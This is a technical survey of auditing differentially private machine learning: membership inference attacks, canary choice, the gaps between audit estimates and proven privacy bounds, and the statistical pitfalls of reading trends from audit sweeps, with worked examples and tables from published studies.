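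Humphries and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about hospitals. Suppose a model trains on patient records from one hospital, and the non-members are patients from other hospitals. The model may reveal what the first hospital's patients are like in general. An attacker can then recognise a member by how closely they match those patients, without detecting any trace of that member's own record.

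Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, so it does not limit this kind of success. Replacing the hospital changes all $n$ records. Applying the definition once per record gives a limit of $e^{n\varepsilon}$ on the ratio of probabilities, which is too large to exclude anything for a realistic $n$. The limit on membership advantage therefore fails, even though the training procedure still satisfies its proven privacy guarantee. That limit does hold if members and non-members are independent draws from the same population.

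Humphries and colleagues sorted US census records into clusters of similar people, trained on 10,000 records from one cluster and took the non-members from the other. Standard attacks, which used no information about the clusters, performed far better than they did after a random split. They report that dependencies of this kind can lead to perfect membership inference even against privately trained models. Attack performance also increased significantly with more ordinary differences between members and non-members, such as hospital records from different regions or census data prepared by different researchers. An epsilon calculated from such an attack is not a lower bound on the true privacy parameter, so a value above the proven bound is not evidence of a bug.

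Auditors have nonetheless tried to work with finished models, which they call zero-run auditing. Dorseuil and colleagues describe two approaches. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi and colleagues, 2024) uses data that the model never saw in training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) corrects for members and non-members often coming from different periods.

The reason for a correction is easiest to see with one record. Suppose its date alone makes it 90% likely to be a member. Someone who has never seen the model can guess "member" and be right nine times in ten. An audit that assumed a fair coin would read this accuracy as an epsilon of 2.2. If $p$ is the probability of membership given everything visible in the record, and memberships are otherwise independent, Bayes' rule with delta at zero limits an attacker who also sees the model to a confidence of

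$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{p\,e^{\varepsilon}+1-p}.$$

When $p$ is 90% and epsilon is 1, the attack's accuracy can be at most 96%. Only accuracy beyond what an attacker could get from $p$ alone counts as leakage from the model.

The auditor has to estimate $p$. If the estimate misses a difference between members and non-members, such as a change in writing style or in how a website formatted its pages, the auditor will attribute that difference to the model and report too high an epsilon. Deciding each canary's membership by coin toss makes $p$ exactly one half, whatever the canary looks like, which no statistical adjustment of a finished dataset can guarantee.

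## Why the estimate and the proven bound differ

Even with unlimited trials, and so no sampling error, an audit's estimate would usually fall below the proven bound, for several possible reasons. The proof may overstate the leakage. The audit's attacker may see or control less than the proof allows, or the audit may use ordinary data when the proof covers the worst possible data. The audit may measure leakage for typical records, or from a single finished model, although the guarantee covers the most exposed record and the whole training procedure. The attack may also be weaker than the best one available.

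Since the true privacy parameter depends on the threat model, a developer who hides the intermediate models has four quantities to keep apart:

$$\text{audit lower bound}\le\text{true parameter, actual attacker}\le\text{true parameter, strongest attacker}\le\text{proven bound}.$$

The gap widens when a poor attack lowers only the audit lower bound, or when a loose proof raises only the proven bound. Restricting the attacker can also lower the true parameter for that attacker without changing the proven bound.

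### Slack in the proof

In their 2019 experiments, Jayaraman and Evans trained models to the same proven epsilon under four accounting methods. The newest method needed much less noise than the two oldest to reach a proven epsilon of 10. At that epsilon, their attack consistently identified 329 members under the newest method and none under the two oldest.

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) regrouped the results by training loss, a rough indicator of the noise. Among models with a loss of about 0.5, the attack identified between 122 and 157 members whichever accounting method was used, although the proven epsilons were 100, 100, 10 and 1.

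They then trained logistic regression models on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, and calculated several bounds for each noise level:

| Noise multiplier | Adding up the epsilons | Advanced composition | Rényi accounting | Attack's true-positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 4.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 5.0% |
| 6.99 | 125 | 12.3 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 1.06 | 8,421 | 37,722 | 10 | 7.8% |
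| 0.44 | 44,770 | 350 million | 100 | 8.9% |

Rényi accounting follows the moments of the random privacy loss, as the method of Abadi and colleagues does. Advanced composition is an older theorem. For $T$ steps that each have a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon_0$, it gives a total of roughly

$$\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)}+T\varepsilon_0\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1).$$

The square root makes the theorem's bound much tighter than plain addition when $\varepsilon_0$ is small. The exponential term dominates when $\varepsilon_0$ is large, which is why the theorem does worse than addition in the bottom two rows. At a noise multiplier of 1.06, the bound for the same training run is 10, 8,421 or 37,722, depending on how it is calculated. The differences come entirely from looseness in the calculations.

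For that run, Erlingsson and colleagues converted the attack's success into a lower bound of 0.04. This understates the attack's success, because they used only the difference between its two error rates. The direct conversion of 7.8% and 5% gives log 1.56, or 0.44, before any correction for chance. The best proven bound was still more than 20 times that.

Adding up the privacy loss across steps now introduces little slack, because newer accountants calculate the total numerically from the distribution of the privacy loss. In 2021, the strongest attacker tested by Nasr, Song and colleagues reached an audit lower bound of 3.6 against a proven upper bound of 4. Better accounting alone could not bring the proven bound below 3.6, and they concluded that further improvement would need new assumptions about what attackers can do.

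### An attacker with less access than the proof allows

The 2021 experiments gave the attacker progressively more power. An attacker with a random CIFAR-10 record and the final model's outputs reached an estimate of 0.31 at a bound of 4. Using a crafted record brought the estimates to within about a factor of 10 of the bound. Access to every intermediate model as well helped only slightly. On the Purchase data at a bound of 2, crafting a new record at every step raised the estimate from 0.25 to 0.37. Setting the gradient directly brought the estimate closer to the bound, reaching 0.3 at a bound of 1.

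Reaching an estimate of 3.6 also required control of the dataset and the learning rate. Nasr, Song and colleagues labelled random inputs with the untrained model's own predictions, which made their gradients zero. They set the learning rate to zero so that the noise could not change the model and make those gradients nonzero. The published gradients then contained only noise and, when present, the canary. Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the proof covers every dataset and learning rate.

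Intermediate models can be more useful to an attacker than this sequence suggests. The attack that first used them took only the average or maximum of the canary's loss over training, which is a crude summary. Two years later, in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) made much better use of the same access. Their canary was a gradient with all its permitted length in one coordinate. At every step they measured how far the noisy gradient pointed along that coordinate. They then estimated the leakage of a single step and used composition theory to calculate the total.

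When the proven bound on epsilon was 8, the estimates ranged from 5.8 to 7.1 on CIFAR-10, Purchase and a set of images with random pixels and labels. The Bayesian version of the method gave estimates of 0.89 to 0.95 at a bound of 1 and 13.8 to 15.1 at a bound of 16. The method needed only two training runs because each step provided an observation. It also detected a planted bug that added too little noise, when the claimed epsilon was 1.27 and the real one was 1.57. Older methods missed the same bug even when the real value was 2.17.

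This is the best evidence that audits with full access can come close to measuring the level of leakage. But Dorseuil and colleagues later obtained an estimate of only about 5.4 at a proven bound of 8 once they chose the threshold validly, and an audit of single steps can miss a mistake in how the code samples batches. More importantly, the audit measures leakage to someone who watches every training step, so a developer who publishes only the final model needs a different number.

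Nasr, Hayes and colleagues estimated that number too, again at a proven bound of 8. They trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without, and looked only at the finished models. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 1.6. It was much lower for a simpler network and for the Purchase data. They detected no leakage for the random images, which had given an estimate of 7.1 with full access. They warned that random batches also lower the estimate in this setting, so the loss of access may not explain the whole drop.

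An intermediate case helps separate the effect of what the attacker can see from the effect of what it can control. When the attacker saw every step but could insert only images, the estimates stayed nearly tight for the wide residual network at bounds below 10, but there was a large gap for the simpler network. The effect of this restriction on the attacker can therefore be very small or large, depending on the architecture.

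#### Final-model audits since 2024

Annamalai and De Cristofaro showed in 2024 that much of the final-model gap depended on where training started. The proof holds for any starting parameters, and earlier auditors had used random ones. Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained the model on separate data of the same kind, so that ordinary records would have small gradients and the canary would stand out. Then they ran private training from there:

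| Proven bound | MNIST, random start | MNIST, chosen start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

These are averages over five audits with only 100 models per side, which limits how large an estimate even a perfect attack could give. The audits trained on the full dataset at every step, so a bound of 10 at a delta of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to Gaussian differential privacy with a mu of 2. With a threshold halfway between the two Gaussians, the best possible attack would then have false-positive and false-negative rates of about 16%. With 100 models per side, correcting for chance raises these rates to about 25%, which gives an epsilon of about 6.3. At a bound of 1, the same calculation gives zero. The MNIST estimate of 6.48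 could therefore come from an attack that was already close to optimal, although choosing the threshold on the same models also raised the estimate. Dorseuil and colleagues' rerun of one of these audits supports this, with an estimate of 8.06 at a bound of 10 after a valid choice of threshold.

The gap nearly closes even without a specially chosen starting point if the model is simple enough. Annamalai and De Cristofaro took a large network already trained on public images and privately trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, which amounts to logistic regression. At a bound of 10, the estimate was 7.69 from a random start and 8.30 from a chosen one.

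Cebere, Bellet and Papernot found that if the attacker inserts a crafted gradient at every step, hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the canary pushes one coordinate by the maximum amount $C$ at each of $T$ steps, and no other record affects that coordinate. Ignoring the learning rate and batch size, which scale everything equally, the total push is $TC$ and the accumulated noise has standard deviation $\sqrt T\,\sigma C$. The final model therefore separates the two cases by

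$$\mu=\frac{TC}{\sqrt T\,\sigma C}=\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

An attacker who sees every step gets a separation of $1/\sigma$ from each one, and combining $T$ steps gives $\sqrt T/\sigma$, the same as for an attacker who sees only the final value. With 100 steps and $\sigma=5$, mu is 2 for both attackers, or an epsilon of 10. The results match because the final value of the coordinate already contains everything the earlier values could reveal about the canary.

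The result depends on adding the same crafted gradient at every step. When the gradient was added at only some steps, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot matched the proven bound only with a loss function built for the purpose and large enough batches. An ordinary photograph has even less influence, because its gradient changes direction and length during training.

Restricting an attacker's access protects privacy only if the developer enforces the restriction. Modi and colleagues point out that trainers can often do this by computing the gradients themselves and never publishing intermediate models. The full-access estimates apply to federated learning, where participants may even send their own gradients. Starting parameters are a less obvious route for an attacker, since a developer who downloads a pretrained model lets a stranger choose them.

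### Ordinary data and an uncertain attacker

Differential privacy holds even if the attacker knows every record except the one in question. For example, suppose a private sum of numbers between −1 and 1 has Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and an attacker wants to know whether the sum includes a particular 1. An attacker who knows all the other numbers can subtract them, and the 1 shifts the remainder by two standard deviations. That is a mu of 2, or an epsilon of 10 at a delta of $10^{-5}$.

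Now suppose the attacker doesn't know 48 of the other numbers, each equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. Their total has a standard deviation of 4, much larger than that of the deliberate noise. The 1 now shifts the result by only a quarter of a standard deviation, so this attacker could demonstrate an epsilon of about 0.9, even though the algorithm is the same.

Lowy and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* They defined practical membership privacy, which builds the attacker's uncertainty about the dataset into the guarantee. For two standard private algorithms, they found that a large differential-privacy epsilon often corresponds to a much smaller parameter under their definition. This could explain why models with a proven epsilon of 7 or more resist known attacks.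 But the extra protection depends on the attacker's uncertainty, so if someone leaks the 48 numbers, only the guarantee with an epsilon of 10 remains.

In training, the gradients of the other records can act as this kind of extra noise. Nasr, Song and colleagues thought this explained much of their gap. Their gradient attack did far better on the artificial dataset, where other records contributed nothing, than on real data. On CIFAR-10, its estimate was below 1 at a bound of 8. But Nasr, Hayes and colleagues later got 5.8 to 7.1 at the same bound on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the gap blamed on ordinary data had come from weaknesses in the attack and the statistics. The later attack used a canary that occupies a single coordinate, which other records barely disturb. Much of the remaining improvement came from converting the results with the correct trade-off curve. With the direct conversion,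 the later CIFAR-10 estimates at a bound of 8 were only 3.6 to 3.9.

Data matter more when the attacker sees only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro varied the size of the training set at a bound of 10. When they went from 100 records to the full set, their estimate fell from 7.41 to 6.48 on MNIST (30,000 records) and from 7.01 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10 (25,000 records). The effect of the starting parameters fits the same explanation. As they increased the preliminary training on MNIST from zero to five passes over the data, the average length of the records' gradients at the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and the estimate rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

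Ordinary records also tend to have shorter gradients than the proof assumes. The proof treats every record's gradient as having the maximum length $C$ at every step, and the noise is proportional to $C$. If a record's gradients are only a tenth that long, its mu is a tenth of the proven value. A mu of 2 becomes 0.2, and the corresponding epsilon falls from 10 to about 0.7. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audits were accordingly looser when they raised $C$ to 10, which added noise in proportion but could not lengthen the records' natural gradients. At a bound of 4, the extra noise also lowered MNIST accuracy from 97.5% with $C=1$ to 95.0% with $C=10$.

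### Average records and single models

Averaging over records can hide a serious leak. Suppose one training record in 1,000 is completely exposed and the rest leak nothing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack detects the exposed record every time and any other member 0.1% of the time, so its average true-positive rate is about 0.2%. The averaged rates give an epsilon of log 2, or 0.7, while the exposed record's own rates give log 1,000, or 6.9. Both are valid lower bounds on the true epsilon if the rates are exact, but 0.7 greatly understates the risk to the person whose record is exposed.

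Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr made this argument in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024). They wanted evaluations to report the leakage of the most vulnerable records, use attacks adapted to each defence, and include a well-tuned DP-SGD model for comparison. One defence they broke was HAMP, which trains on softened labels and disguises the model's confidence in its responses but leaves the predicted label unchanged. So the attack uses the labels: it queries the model on 18 flipped or shifted copies of an image and records which copies are labelled correctly. A small classifier, fitted on other models with known membership, then uses the 18 results to guess whether the image was in the training data.

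Modi and colleagues reproduced the attack in 2026, using 500 mislabelled images to represent vulnerable records. It detected 28.5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is a raw epsilon of 5.7. HAMP has no proven bound, so anyone relying on weaker attacks or average records would have had no warning of this leakage.

Records from small groups can be more exposed than others. Modi and colleagues trained models on coloured MNIST digits in which 75% of each class had one colour and 25% the other. At a proven bound of 10, the estimate was 1.15 for a canary from the minority colour and 0.04 for one from the majority colour. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak, because both estimates were zero when they chose the threshold on held-out models.

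An audit can also measure less than the guarantee covers if it examines only one finished model. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, including all the models it might have produced. Suppose a procedure publishes its entire training set one time in 100 and otherwise publishes nothing. No finite epsilon holds for any delta below 1%, yet an auditor who examined a single output would find no leakage 99 times out of 100.

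Negoescu and colleagues made the distinction between a trained model and its training procedure explicit in their 2023 paper Epsilon\*. The paper's metric, also called Epsilon\*, estimates the privacy loss of one trained model from its behaviour on members and non-members, without retraining. This is useful to a company about to release that model, but a low value does not show that the training procedure is safe, since the next run could produce a model that leaks more.

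Single-run audits that decide each canary's membership by coin toss give a valid lower bound for the procedure, but their estimates can be lower than those from audits of many models. For mislabelled CIFAR-10 images at a proven bound of 10, Modi and colleagues estimated 0.20 from one model with 500 candidate canaries, and 0.47 from 400 models with a single canary. They used a different statistic for each estimate, so the number of models may explain only part of the difference.

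### An attack short of the best possible

The same training procedure can look several times more or less private depending on which canary the auditor picks. Modi and colleagues tested three canaries against ordinary DP-SGD at a proven bound of 10. The first was a random image with a wrong label. The second was an adversarial image, which they altered in small steps until the model assigned it to a chosen class. The third was ClipBKD, which Jagielski and colleagues devised in 2020. It places the canary along the direction in which the training data vary least, to minimise interference from other records.

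| Canary | MNIST, usual convention | CIFAR-10, usual convention | CIFAR-10, held-out threshold, Gaussian curve | CIFAR-10, held-out threshold, direct conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial image | 3.03 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 2.93 | 1.52 | 0.25 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the mislabelled image with a different canary raised the estimate from 0.47 to 2.93. The noise, the proof and the attacker's access did not change, and the models' test accuracy stayed at about 71%. At least 2.46 of the gap between the mislabelled image's estimate and the proven bound was therefore due to the attack.

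The ranking of the estimates is more reliable than their exact values. The usual convention is to choose the threshold on the same models used for the estimate and to assume a Gaussian trade-off curve, both of which can inflate the estimate. When Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the models and used the direct conversion, only ClipBKD still showed any leakage on CIFAR-10. The estimates also vary between experiments. In a separate test, a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image gave 0.73 instead of 0.47. That variation is too small to explain ClipBKD's lead, but it could account for much of the difference between the mislabelled and adversarial images.

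Canary rankings don't reliably carry over between settings. In their final-model audits, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues got their strongest results from blank and mislabelled images. Modi and colleagues found that the mislabelled image was the weakest of their three canaries. An auditor who copies the best canary from an earlier paper may be using a poor one for their own model.

Better canaries cannot make up for an attacker who knows too little about the population the data came from. In membership inference, the attacker has to judge whether a model fits a record unusually well, which requires knowing how well the model would fit similar records it wasn't trained on. Attackers learn this from reference samples. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) studied how many samples they need in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*.

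They studied a simple case in which an algorithm receives $n$ samples from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian and publishes an estimate of the mean. Let the expected squared error of the estimate be $\rho^2 d$, measured relative to the spread of the data. Up to constants, an attacker may need

$$n+n^2\rho^2$$

reference samples to do as well as someone who knows the distribution exactly. For the plain sample mean, $\rho^2$ is about $1/n$, so a number of samples similar to the training set is enough. With more noise, the requirement grows quickly. For 10,000 training samples and $\rho^2=0.01$, the expression comes to about a million, or 100 times the size of the training set.

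Commonly used attacks take a restricted form that needs only about $n$ reference samples and cannot benefit from many more. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman concluded that such attacks may underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do. Their theorem concerns the mean of a Gaussian, and nobody has shown that the same formula holds for neural networks. Still, in audits of private training, a standard attack could fall further behind the best one as noise increases, because noise makes membership harder to detect and can also increase the amount of data an attacker needs to detect any remaining leakage.

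### Telling the causes apart

Nasr, Song and colleagues reached an estimate of 3.6 against a proven bound of 4, which showed that their first estimate of 0.31 was far too low for an attacker with full access. They did not determine how much an attacker who sees only the final model could learn. For that attacker, the true parameter might be anywhere from 0.31 to 3.6.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro's CIFAR-10 results pose the same problem. With a random start, their estimate was 0.69 at a bound of 10. Choosing the starting parameters raised it to 4.96, and then shrinking the training set to 100 records raised it to 7.01. There is no fixed way to divide the gap among its causes, because both changes work by reducing interference from other records. If they had shrunk the training set first, the increases of 4.27 from the starting parameters and 2.05 from the smaller training set might have been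 quite different.

Experiments can still identify some of the causes if the auditor changes one thing at a time. If a better accountant gives a tighter upper bound for the same run, the original bound was loose. If a different canary raises a valid lower bound under the same threat model, the earlier attack was too weak. An increase that comes from giving the attacker more access is harder to interpret, because the true parameter for the new attacker may also be higher. When nothing the auditor tries raises the estimate, the true parameter may be low, or every attack tried may share the same weakness.

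## When a trend in the estimates reflects a trend in the leakage

An audit that falls far short of the proven bound is a poor measure of how large the leakage is, but it may still show how the leakage changes. An estimate's level is its size, and its shape is how it changes as one training setting varies. An auditor measures the shape with a sweep, which is a series of audits that vary one setting, such as the number of steps, and hold everything else fixed. If the estimate doubles over the sweep, that suggests the leakage doubled too.

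Audit lower bounds alone don't support that conclusion. Suppose they put epsilon at 1 or more for one setting and at 3 or more for another. The true value could still be 6 for both, or higher for the first, because a lower bound doesn't limit the truth from above. Reading the trend as a trend in leakage takes four further premises:

1. The attack captures about the same share of the available signal at every setting. This share is the attack efficiency.
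2. The estimates stay clear of the floor at zero and of the ceiling set by the number of models.
3. The differences between the estimates exceed the sampling error.
4. The auditor uses the same statistical conventions throughout.

Steady attack efficiency is the hardest of these to check, because nobody can calculate the efficiency without already knowing the leakage.

### A case in which the leakage is known

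Suppose DP-SGD trains on the full dataset at every step with a noise multiplier of 5. For an attacker who sees every step, the leakage after $T$ steps is exactly

$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt T}{5} = 0.2\sqrt T .$$

The table compares this with the results of two imperfect attacks, ignoring sampling error. One always recovers half of the true mu. The other recovers all of it at 25 steps, half at 100 and a quarter at 400, so its efficiency falls as $1/\sqrt T$. The epsilons are for a delta of $10^{-5}$.

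| Steps | True mu | True epsilon | Mu at constant efficiency | Epsilon at constant efficiency | Mu at falling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 10.0 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 400 | 4 | 24.4 | 2 | 10.0 | 1 |

The estimates from the attack with constant efficiency are off by half, but they track the growth in mu exactly. The other attack gives the same estimate all three times, so an auditor relying on it would conclude that extra steps don't reduce privacy, even though the leakage quadrupled.

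If the true mu grows with the number of steps T as $T^a$ and the attack's efficiency changes as $T^b$, the estimated mu grows as $T^{a+b}$. An auditor observes only the sum of the two exponents. If an attack loses half its efficiency in a sweep from 25 to 400 steps, $b$ is −0.25, so square-root growth in the true mu looks like fourth-root growth. If the same loss happened between 25 and 100 steps, $b$ would be −0.5 and the estimate would not grow at all. A wider sweep therefore reduces the distortion, unless the efficiency keeps falling over the added range.

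Converting mu to epsilon distorts the ratios even when the attack's efficiency is constant. In the example, the true mu and the attack's mu both grow fourfold, but the true epsilon grows 5.6-fold and the attack's epsilon 5.0-fold. Someone comparing epsilons would conclude that the attack captured 46% of the leakage at 25 steps and only 41% at 400. But the conversion preserves the order of the settings, since a larger mu always means a larger epsilon at the same delta. To test a growth rate, an auditor should either work in mu, if a Gaussian curve is justified, or convert the theory's prediction into epsilon before comparing it with the estimates.

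The proven bound limits how much a change in attack efficiency can distort the trend, because no attack can capture more than the whole signal. At constant efficiency, the estimate and the bound place mu between 0.5 and 1 at 25 steps and between 2 and 4 at 400 steps. These ranges show that the leakage grew at least twofold and at most eightfold, even if the efficiency changed. The direction is certain whenever the lower bound at one setting exceeds the proven bound at another. With an attack that captures only a tenth of the signal, the ranges would be 0.1 to 1 and 0.4 to 4, which are compatible with a large rise or a fall. Inferring a trend in leakage from weak attacks, which include most attacks on final models, therefore depends entirely on the assumption that efficiency is steady.

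### Canaries that interfere with one another

Audits that put many canaries into a single training run give a reason to doubt that premise. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves that for some algorithms, even the best possible attacker in such an audit cannot approach the true privacy parameter. This can happen for three reasons: the algorithm may protect a few records much worse than the rest, it may rarely produce revealing outputs, or its output may mix the records together so that their effects interfere.

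One example of interference is an algorithm that publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Someone who knows every bit but one can work out the last with certainty, so the algorithm has no privacy by the standard definition. But a one-run audit sets every bit by coin toss, and with more than two bits, no guesser can expect to get more than half of them right.

In their example of rare outputs, a procedure publishes its entire input with probability $p$ and otherwise publishes nothing. The best attainable share of correct guesses is $\tfrac12+\tfrac p2$. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises that share from 55% to 75%, and the corresponding epsilon estimate from 0.2 to 1.1, but with delta at zero the true epsilon is infinite in both cases. The rising estimate reflects a real increase in how much a typical run reveals, but it does not measure the worst case that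 differential privacy is meant to cover.

Keinan and colleagues single out interference as a particular obstacle in DP-SGD. A small calculation shows how it can bend a sweep over noise. Suppose 17 canaries each push the same coordinate by one unit if they are in the data, and a coin toss decides whether each one is. For any one canary, the other 16 add a random total with a variance of 4. If the deliberate noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the true mu is $1/\sigma$, but the attacker, who doesn't know which other canaries are present, gets only about

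$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+4}} .$$

When $\sigma$ falls from 4 to 1, the leakage (the true $\mu$) quadruples from 0.25 to 1, while the attacker's estimate roughly doubles from 0.22 to 0.45. The estimate rises more slowly because interference matters more as the deliberate noise shrinks.

The problem disappears if each canary shifts a different coordinate. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes this as the favourable case for auditing a Gaussian mechanism in one run, because with at least as many dimensions as canaries, the auditor can recover each canary's membership independently of the others. With too few dimensions, the auditor has to go back to using many runs.

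In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in neural networks. They used 1,000 candidate canaries in a CIFAR-10 experiment and recorded how much each canary's own presence changed its score. Without interference, that change would be the same whichever other canaries were present, so they measured interference by the variance of the change across subsets of canaries. They then adjusted the canary images to make the network's internal representations of them closer to orthogonal. This cut the measured interference about tenfold and raised the true-positive rate from 11% to 31% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Changing only the canaries therefore raised mu from about 0.4 to 1.15 on a Gaussian curve.

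The choice of canary also affected how the leakage seemed to differ between datasets:

| Canaries | True-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 5% | 6% |
| Mislabelled images | 22% | 33% |
| Optimised, low interference | 31% | 35% |

Detection was 50% higher on CIFAR-100 when measured with mislabelled images, and about an eighth higher when measured with optimised canaries. With random images, it barely rose above the 5% expected from guessing. All three results show a difference in the same direction, but none reliably measures its size.

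Private training can also change the relative strength of two attacks. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Dagréou and colleagues' optimised canaries had a true-positive rate of 31%, compared with 15% for canaries from Boglioni and colleagues' earlier method. In an audit of differentially private training, the two sets gave comparable results. Either the efficiency of at least one attack changed, or the noise pushed both estimates so close to their minimum that the difference no longer showed.

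### Agreement between attacks

An auditor can't measure an attack's efficiency directly, but can partly check whether it stays constant by repeating the sweep with a second attack. If the ratio between the two attacks' results changes along the sweep, the efficiency of at least one attack is changing. If the ratio stays constant, both efficiencies may be constant, or they may be changing in proportion.

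In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on image classifiers trained without differential privacy. They plotted each training record by its true-positive and false-positive rates and measured how far the average position moved during training. Their main attack was the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, which compares a record's loss on the model with its loss on models trained with and without it. They repeated the measurements with an older attack by Shokri and colleagues, which trains a classifier to recognise members from a model's outputs.

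| Movement of the average record | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio attack | 12.8 | 48.7 | 114.1 | 135.0 |
| Older attack | 9.5 | 35.2 | 85.3 | 102.2 |
| Ratio | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that both attacks rank the datasets in the same order. The nearly constant ratio is stronger evidence, since two attacks could produce the same ranking even if their estimates grew at very different rates. Across three network architectures on CIFAR-10, the ratio varied slightly more, at 0.82, 0.74 and 0.75.

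However, both attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target, and both have access only to the target's outputs. Anything that made membership harder to infer from the outputs, but not from the parameters, would weaken both attacks. An attack that used gradients would be a harder test.

Attacks that detect similar numbers of members can also detect different ones. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with the previous study, compared three attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same false-positive rate and found little overlap among the members they detected. The members detected also differed widely between three copies of a single attack built from the same data with different random seeds. Combining attacks raised the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% to five times that of the best single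 attack. The best attack was therefore missing most of the detectable members, which leaves plenty of room for its efficiency to change. An auditor who runs one copy of an attack per setting may also mistake the effect of a different seed for an effect of the setting.

Attacks can agree because they share a weakness. Modi and colleagues developed a filter for DP-SGD that regularly drops the records with the most unusual gradients, without changing the proven bound. At a bound of 10 on MNIST, it cut the estimates for the ClipBKD canary and the adversarial image to 0, and the estimate for the mislabelled image from 2.45 to 0.69. All three canaries are designed to be outliers, the kind of record the filter removes. Modi and colleagues accept that the lower estimates could mean either that the filter lowers the true privacy parameter or that current audits miss some of the leakage.

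### The floor and the ceiling

Audit lower bounds have a floor of zero because a negative epsilon would be meaningless. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a private algorithm called Private Evolution, includes this floor in the standard conversion. If neither of the two logarithms is positive after the correction for chance, the result is zero, whether there is no leakage or too little for the audit to detect.

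One CIFAR-10 audit by Modi and colleagues, at a proven bound of 2, returned a 90% confidence interval for epsilon of 0.0 to 0.0. Both ends are at the minimum possible value, so the interval's zero width does not indicate precision, and Modi and colleagues describe it as not very informative.

When estimates are near the floor, they exaggerate how steeply the leakage grows. In the Gaussian example, the attack with constant efficiency has a mu of 0.5, 1 and 2. If the auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without at each setting, and places the threshold halfway between the two Gaussians, the expected error rates are about 40%, 31% and 16%. The Clopper–Pearson correction raises them to about 47%, 38% and 22%, which correspond to a mu of 0.14, 0.62 and 1.56. The estimates therefore rise 11-fold while the attack's actual mu rises fourfold, and the apparent growth exponent is 0.86 instead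 of 0.5. With 10,000 models on each side, the corrected values of mu are 0.45, 0.95 and 1.94, a 4.3-fold rise that is close to the actual one.

The correction is a good way to avoid overstating the leakage at one setting. To estimate a growth rate, the auditor would do better to fit the uncorrected estimates, with intervals around them, and use the corrected ones only for statements about the level of leakage.

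The ceiling on the estimates can also hide a real trend in the leakage. With 200 models on each side, a direct conversion cannot certify an epsilon above about 4.0, even for a flawless attack. In the Gaussian example, the true epsilon rises from 10.0 at 100 steps to 24.4 at 400, and this audit could not detect the increase. Assuming a Gaussian curve raises the ceiling but does not remove it. An attack that makes no errors on 200 models per side then gives a mu of about 4.2, or an epsilon of about 26. Estimates flatten out near a ceiling, which can look like evidence that further training leaks nothing more. One safeguard is to simulate scores from Gaussians with a known mu, put them through the same calculation, and see what trend comes out.

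### Differences smaller than the sampling error

Modest changes in a setting are hard to detect. In the Gaussian example, going from 25 to 50 steps raises the half-efficient attack's mu from 0.50 to 0.71. With 200 models on each side, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, and the difference of 0.21 has a standard error of 0.18. An auditor would need around 1,200 models on each side, at both settings, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Going from 25 to 400 steps raises mu by 1.5, which is more than seven standard errors even with 200 models on each side.

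Modi and colleagues found three cases in which their filter seemed to increase leakage: MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 2, and the Purchase data at a bound of 6. The confidence intervals with and without the filter overlapped for MNIST and Purchase, and the CIFAR-10 case was the one with the interval from zero to zero. They attributed the reversals to the limited number of models, which is plausible. By the same reasoning, equally small differences in the filter's favour aren't evidence that it reduces leakage.

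In another experiment, Modi and colleagues blended a blank canary with a mislabelled image in five proportions and audited each blend on CIFAR-10 at a proven bound of 10. From blank to fully mislabelled, the estimates were 0.46, 0.42, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.73. The researchers saw no clear trend, but someone who tested only the last three blends might report that leakage more than doubles as the canary gets stronger. On MNIST, the five estimates all lay between 2.45 and 2.50.

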